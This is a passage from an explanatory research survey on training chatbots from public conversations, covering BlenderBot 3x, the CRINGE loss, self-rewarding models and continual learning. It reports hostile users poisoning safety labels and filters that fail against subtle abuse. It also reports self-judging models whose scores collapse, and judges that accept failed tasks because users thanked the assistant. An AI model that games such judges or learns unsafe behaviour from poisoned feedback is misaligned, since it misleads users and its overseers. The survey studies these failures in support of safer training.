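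The table shows how often the final classifier was wrong on new messages with correct labels. In the last three columns, half of the users were unreliable in the way described.

| Filter | All honest | Reversed labels | Careless labels | Subtle abuse labeled safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Suspect messages | 5% | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| Suspect users | 6% | 23% | 13% | 38% |
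| Combined | 5% | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| Weighted | 4% | 15% | 9% | 30% |
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

The combined filter cut the error from 31% to 12% when some users reversed labels, and raised it only from 4% to 5% when everyone was honest. It found 83% of the false labels, while the message filter found 68%. Nearly half of the messages it removed had been correctly labeled, but losing them did less harm than keeping the mislabeled ones.

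A user's record helped only when combined with a check on each message. Removing all of a user's messages worked less well than removing individual messages, because even hostile users labeled one message in five correctly and the training set was too small to lose those labels. For careless users, who often labeled at random, adding the user's record to the message filter made no difference.

All of these filters need honest labels to outnumber false ones. When half of all labels were wrong, a classifier trained without a filter did no better than guessing, so its predictions would be useless for spotting false labels.

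The last column is the most worrying for a public chatbot. The users in it wrote only unsafe messages that were hard to recognize and labeled them all safe. Every filter in the table made the result worse. Ju and colleagues suggest this is partly because the training data had no correctly labeled examples of such messages. Conversations with the public are similar in that people don't label their own messages, so a builder who trains on all of them in effect treats them all as acceptable.

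The team also tested filtering on 527 messages that crowdworkers had judged good or bad, taken from 81 public conversations with BlenderBot 3. This time they used an existing safety classifier trained on reliable labels, so hostile users could not corrupt it. The weighted filter again identified bad messages more accurately than judging each message alone. The team did not retrain a chatbot on the filtered messages, so this tested only detection.

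Shuster and colleagues also checked the likes and dislikes that visitors gave the bot. In a sample of rated messages from the 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3, crowdworkers agreed with 79% of the dislikes and 70% of the likes. The comparison was stricter on likes, because a message counted as disliked if any one of three crowdworkers objected to it. The team did not yet know how many of the disagreements came from hostile users and how many from ordinary differences of opinion.

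## Retraining on public conversations, and the step to models that judge their own answers

The 2022 studies tested ways to spot bad feedback from the public but did not retrain the chatbot on what the public had said. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) did so in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, and named the retrained model BlenderBot 3x.

### What the public wrote

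The team analyzed 227,637 conversations from August 5 to November 17, 2022, all from visitors who had agreed to share them. Meta's public release is larger, at over 353,000 conversations, because it includes later ones that the team did not use in its experiments.

About 30% of participants sent toxic messages or tried to provoke the bot. The team called a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and 26% of conversations met this definition. They admit that the cutoff is fairly arbitrary, and a cutoff of 1% would have raised the share to 47%.

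Crowdworkers judged about 13,000 messages. They rated 83% of the bot's messages as good, compared with 66% of its visitors' messages. In adversarial conversations, the figures were 77% for the bot and 45.5% for the visitors.

Visitors put a thumbs up or down on fewer than 5% of the bot's messages, and crowdworkers often disagreed with their ratings. The crowdworkers rated 90% of the liked messages as good, but also 82.5% of the unmarked ones. They saw nothing wrong with 38% of the messages that visitors had marked as off topic, or with 53% of those marked as nonsensical. "Off topic" marks were about as reliable in adversarial conversations as in others, so people who insult a chatbot may still give honest feedback on it.

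### From a few marks to a label on every message

With so few marks, the team needed a reward model to label the remaining messages. A model trained only on the public's marks agreed with paid crowdworkers 80.7% of the time. Removing users whose marks often disagreed with the model's predictions raised that to 82.0%, and training on crowdworkers' ratings instead gave 88.8%. Crowdworkers' ratings were far more informative per message, and 1,931 of them were enough for 82.5%, slightly more than about 79,000 public marks achieved. But crowdworkers also supplied the test's correct answers, which favors a model trained on their ratings. The final reward model used both sources and some existing safety datasets.

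The team used it to label every bot message in the conversations. The chatbot learned to imitate the good messages in the usual way. For the bad ones, the team used a method from Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*. For each token of a bad reply, the method draws an alternative from the model's own most likely choices at that point and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,s^- - s^+}\right)$$

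where $s^-$ is the model's raw score for the bad reply's token and $s^+$ its score for the alternative. Suppose the bot has told a racing fan that "F1 is a metric", with a score of 2 for "metric" and 1 for the alternative, "sport". The loss is 1.31, and training lowers the first score and raises the second. Once "sport" leads by 2, the loss is only 0.13 and there is little left to correct.

Unlike DIRECTOR, the method needs no second output, so it works with existing models. It relies on the model's other likely words being better than the one in the bad reply. It also penalizes harmless words such as "is" and "a", because the label applies to the whole reply.

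Training can then continue in rounds, in which the retrained model writes new replies, a classifier labels them, and the model trains on those too. In a test with toxic prompts, Adolphs and colleagues raised the share of safe replies from 94.5% after one round to 99.9% after further training on the model's own replies. The same classifier labeled the training data and graded these replies, but the method also scored better on a different toxicity detector.

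### Which data helped

Xu and colleagues first compared ways of using the conversations to improve the 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3. For each version, the table shows how many replies the reward model rated as good and how much the wording of its replies overlapped with replies written by lab members.

| Added to the training data | Approved by reward model | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3% | 16.52 |
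| Other public datasets | 82.9% | 16.29 |
| Those and all visitors' messages | 79.0% | 15.27 |
| Those and all bot messages | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Those and bot messages marked by visitors | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| Those and bot messages labeled by a reward model trained on public marks | 89.5% | 16.78 |
| Those and only the good bot messages, chosen by the full reward model | 90.3% | 16.64 |
| Those and good and bad bot messages, labeled by the full reward model | 90.4% | 17.48 |
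| The same, with a second round | 94.5% | 17.76 |

(The running text of the report gives 90.4% for the second round, which is the result for the first.)

The approval scores are partly circular. In the last three rows, the reward model that graded the replies had also labeled the training data, so a chatbot could score well by learning the reward model's mistakes. Word overlap is a cruder measure but doesn't have this problem, and it also improved. Adding bad examples raised overlap from 16.64 to 17.48 while approval hardly changed, which suggests the bad examples were useful.

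Imitating visitors made the bot worse, although imitating players had improved the bots in LIGHT. Many of the visitors' messages were poor, and the test measured only the bot's side of the conversation. The visitors' ratings were more useful, but mainly as training data for a reward model. With that reward model, the bot reached 89.5% approval without any paid ratings in the labeling, close to the 90.4% it reached with them.

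### Three rounds at full size

The team then trained the 175-billion-parameter model for three rounds. Crowdworkers rated replies to a sample of 213 public conversations that the reward model had not trained on. They marked 85.3% of the original BlenderBot 3's replies as good, compared with 88.7% after the first round, 90.9% after the second and 94.4% after the third.

These ratings came from people, so they are much better evidence than the reward model's approval. But they don't show that repetition alone caused the later gains, because the team also changed the labeling in the second round. The reward model had been missing some poor replies, so the team added handwritten rules to catch repeated phrases and missing punctuation. They also began to use only labels that were more than 80% certain. The share of nonsensical replies rose from 4.6% to 6.0% in the first round, then fell to 2.5%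 by the third.

The public liked the new model better too. Visitors gave a thumbs up to 3.47% of its messages, compared with 2.12% for the original, and a thumbs down to 1.40%, compared with 1.63%. This test covered only 957 conversations. If they were as long as the earlier ones and split evenly between the models, the new model received about 80 more likes and 13 fewer dislikes. The difference in dislikes could easily be chance. Unlike the crowdworkers, visitors also marked slightly more of the new model's messages as repetitive or nonsensical.

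### Approval did not bring safety

The crowdworkers' sample contained only conversations in which the visitor had said nothing unsafe. The team went back to the smaller model to test harder cases. In the most adversarial conversations, 64.2% of the original version's replies were safe. After one round of training on good and bad messages, the share fell to 59.8%, even though the reward model's training data had included safety examples. Xu and colleagues suggest that safety was only one of many things that affected the reward model's labels, and that it labeled some unsafe messages as good.

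Using known unsafe replies as bad examples raised the share of safe replies to only 64.8% and often made the bot incoherent. These examples showed the model what to avoid but not what to say instead. When the team replaced each unsafe reply with a fixed request to change the subject, 99.4% of replies were safe, but the bot also changed the subject in ordinary conversations. Only 39.7% of its replies passed the reward model's check.

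The team solved this by teaching the bot when a refusal was out of place. They varied the wording of refusals to mention the visitor's topic, and used the same refusals as bad examples in harmless conversations. The share of safe replies reached 99.6% in the hardest conversations, and approval returned to 90.4%. These figures may be too high, because an automatic classifier both found the unsafe training examples and graded the results.

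### The model as its own judge

BlenderBot 3x still depended on people to train its reward model. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had one model both answer requests and judge the answers. They started with Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. A separate model then produced new requests. The fine-tuned model wrote four answers to each and scored them out of five for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The team trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest, then repeated the process with the improved model.

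For this they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the better and worse answers, $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before this training. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference. The CRINGE loss can be written as $-\log\sigma(s^+ - s^-)$, which has the same form as the DPO loss but compares two tokens instead of two whole answers.

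After the initial fine-tuning, the model's answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9% of the time on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. Two rounds of self-rewarding raised the win rate to 15.4% and then 20.4%. GPT-4 chose the winners, and the model's average answer became 2.3 times as long, which may have helped its scores. The researchers' own blind comparisons on 50 requests also favored the later versions. Gains in mathematics were small, and the team ran no safety tests.

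The model also became a slightly better judge, agreeing with human rankings on 81.7% of answer pairs, up from 78.7%. But most of its skill as a judge still came from people. When trained without the scoring examples, which the team had checked against human rankings, it agreed with people on only 65.1% of pairs.

The link between self-rewarding models and the chatbot research is partly documented. Jing Xu, Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and Weston worked on the CRINGE loss, BlenderBot 3x and self-rewarding models. Yuan and colleagues cite the CRINGE loss and say their rounds of training resemble a later version of it that uses pairs. The similarity to the self-feeding chatbot is easier to see in hindsight. The 2024 paper does not cite that chatbot, and its new training data came from the model instead of users.

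### Why self-judging worked this time

In 2019, the chatbot got worse when it trained on its own replies, even after a classifier had filtered them. A more capable judge is one likely reason the later result was different. Llama 2 70B could compare answers to some extent before it was trained to score them, although this depended heavily on the instructions. Changing the description of the five-point scale lowered its agreement with people from 65.1% to 26.6%.

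The training method also relied less on each judgment being accurate. The 2019 bot imitated every reply that passed the filter, including the bad ones. A preference pair is useful if the higher-scoring answer is the better one, even if neither is excellent. When Yuan and colleagues trained only on high-scoring answers, the model did not improve, which suggests that the comparison mattered.

The tasks also differed, and it is easier to say what makes an answer helpful than what makes small talk good. Neither study separates these explanations. Self-judging also remained weak on problems that require a chain of correct steps. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes the earlier methods as poor at mathematics and has the model judge each step of a solution instead.

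### Back to users' conversations

In 2025, Weston, Jin and colleagues returned to learning from real users, citing both the self-feeding chatbot and BlenderBot 3x. Besides revising answers that users had complained about, they developed a method for requests that drew no complaint. They summarized each user's preferences from past conversations and had Llama-3.1-8B write 64 answers to a request. A reward model, given the summary, picked the best and worst answers for that user, and the team trained Llama on the pair.

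An AI judge compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones for how well they suited the user. The trained model won 61.0% of the time, compared with 38.2% before training and 52.7% when the reward model was given no information about the user. On AlpacaEval, which has no user histories, the trained model scored 77.9% with that information used in training and 77.0% without it, so almost all of the improvement there came from having a good reward model.

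To avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, the team kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new replies. This made the data less natural, because users' complaints were about answers Llama had never given. The dataset was also fixed, and the team expects larger gains from a deployed model that keeps learning.

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what could happen if it did. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, attempted 30 online shopping tasks a day for simulated users and trained each night on the attempts that a judge accepted. When the model judged itself, with help from the user's comments, its average score rose from 15 to 52 out of 100 by about day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14, and was 5 after a year. A model that learned from the true outcomes ended the year at 61.

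Using a separate model to read users' reactions had its own problems. One version counted it as a success when users thanked the assistant for trying, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night. With a stricter version, four of five runs stayed close to the true-outcome model for two weeks but then declined, perhaps because it accepted only about two attempts a day. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers could not see whether the assistant had changed a booking and often thanked it anyway. As a result, 80% of the conversations that the stricter version accepted were failures.

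These results don't contradict the self-rewarding experiment, which used a model more than 100 times larger and stopped after three versions. But they show that a few rounds of improvement are weak evidence of what happens over months.

Feedback can be hard to learn from even when the user knows exactly what went wrong. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a message that corrects a fact, suggests a kitchen analogy and asks for a poem. The correction should change how the model normally answers, while the analogy suits only some requests and the poem has nothing to do with the original answer. Their method therefore trains one add-on for general corrections and another for preferences that apply only in certain cases.

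### Selection as a hidden reward

Users can also shape a model without giving any feedback. If they publish the answers they like and a developer later trains on text from the web, their choices determine what the next model learns. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, prove that this amounts to a simple form of reinforcement learning. Let $R$ be 1 for an answer $y$ to a request $x$ that someone keeps and 0 for one that they discard. Training on the kept answers moves the model in the direction

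$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

which is also the update for a model that earns a reward of 1 for each kept answer.

After five generations of training on its own successful solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model solved more than twice as many planning puzzles as it had at the start. A program checked the solutions, so the experiment does not show what real users would select. Corrêa and colleagues warn that the hidden reward could work against safety training, because nobody has written it down or checked it.

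### Weston's case for keeping people involved

Weston now argues that people should stay involved in improving AI. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) call autonomous self-improvement "fraught with danger". They list as open problems whether self-rewarding models' judgments are reliable and whether those judgments align with human values. They propose "co-improvement", in which developers build AI specifically to do research with people, from choosing problems to analyzing results. They expect this to be faster and safer, since people can correct the direction of the research along the way. The article is a position paper and has no experiments to support either claim.

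*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which lists Weston among its senior authors, offers some evidence that human direction still helps. The team had an AI agent design tests for other AI agents. Working alone, the agent produced a test that was too easy to be useful, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 98 out of 100. When a researcher described the aim in one sentence, the model scored 83.1 and 90.7 on the two resulting tests. Detailed instructions and a selection of sources lowered those scores to 65.9 and 84.4. Each test had only ten tasks, and the agent working alone had a single run and chose its own subject, so part of the difference may come from the topic. The team expects the results to change as models improve.
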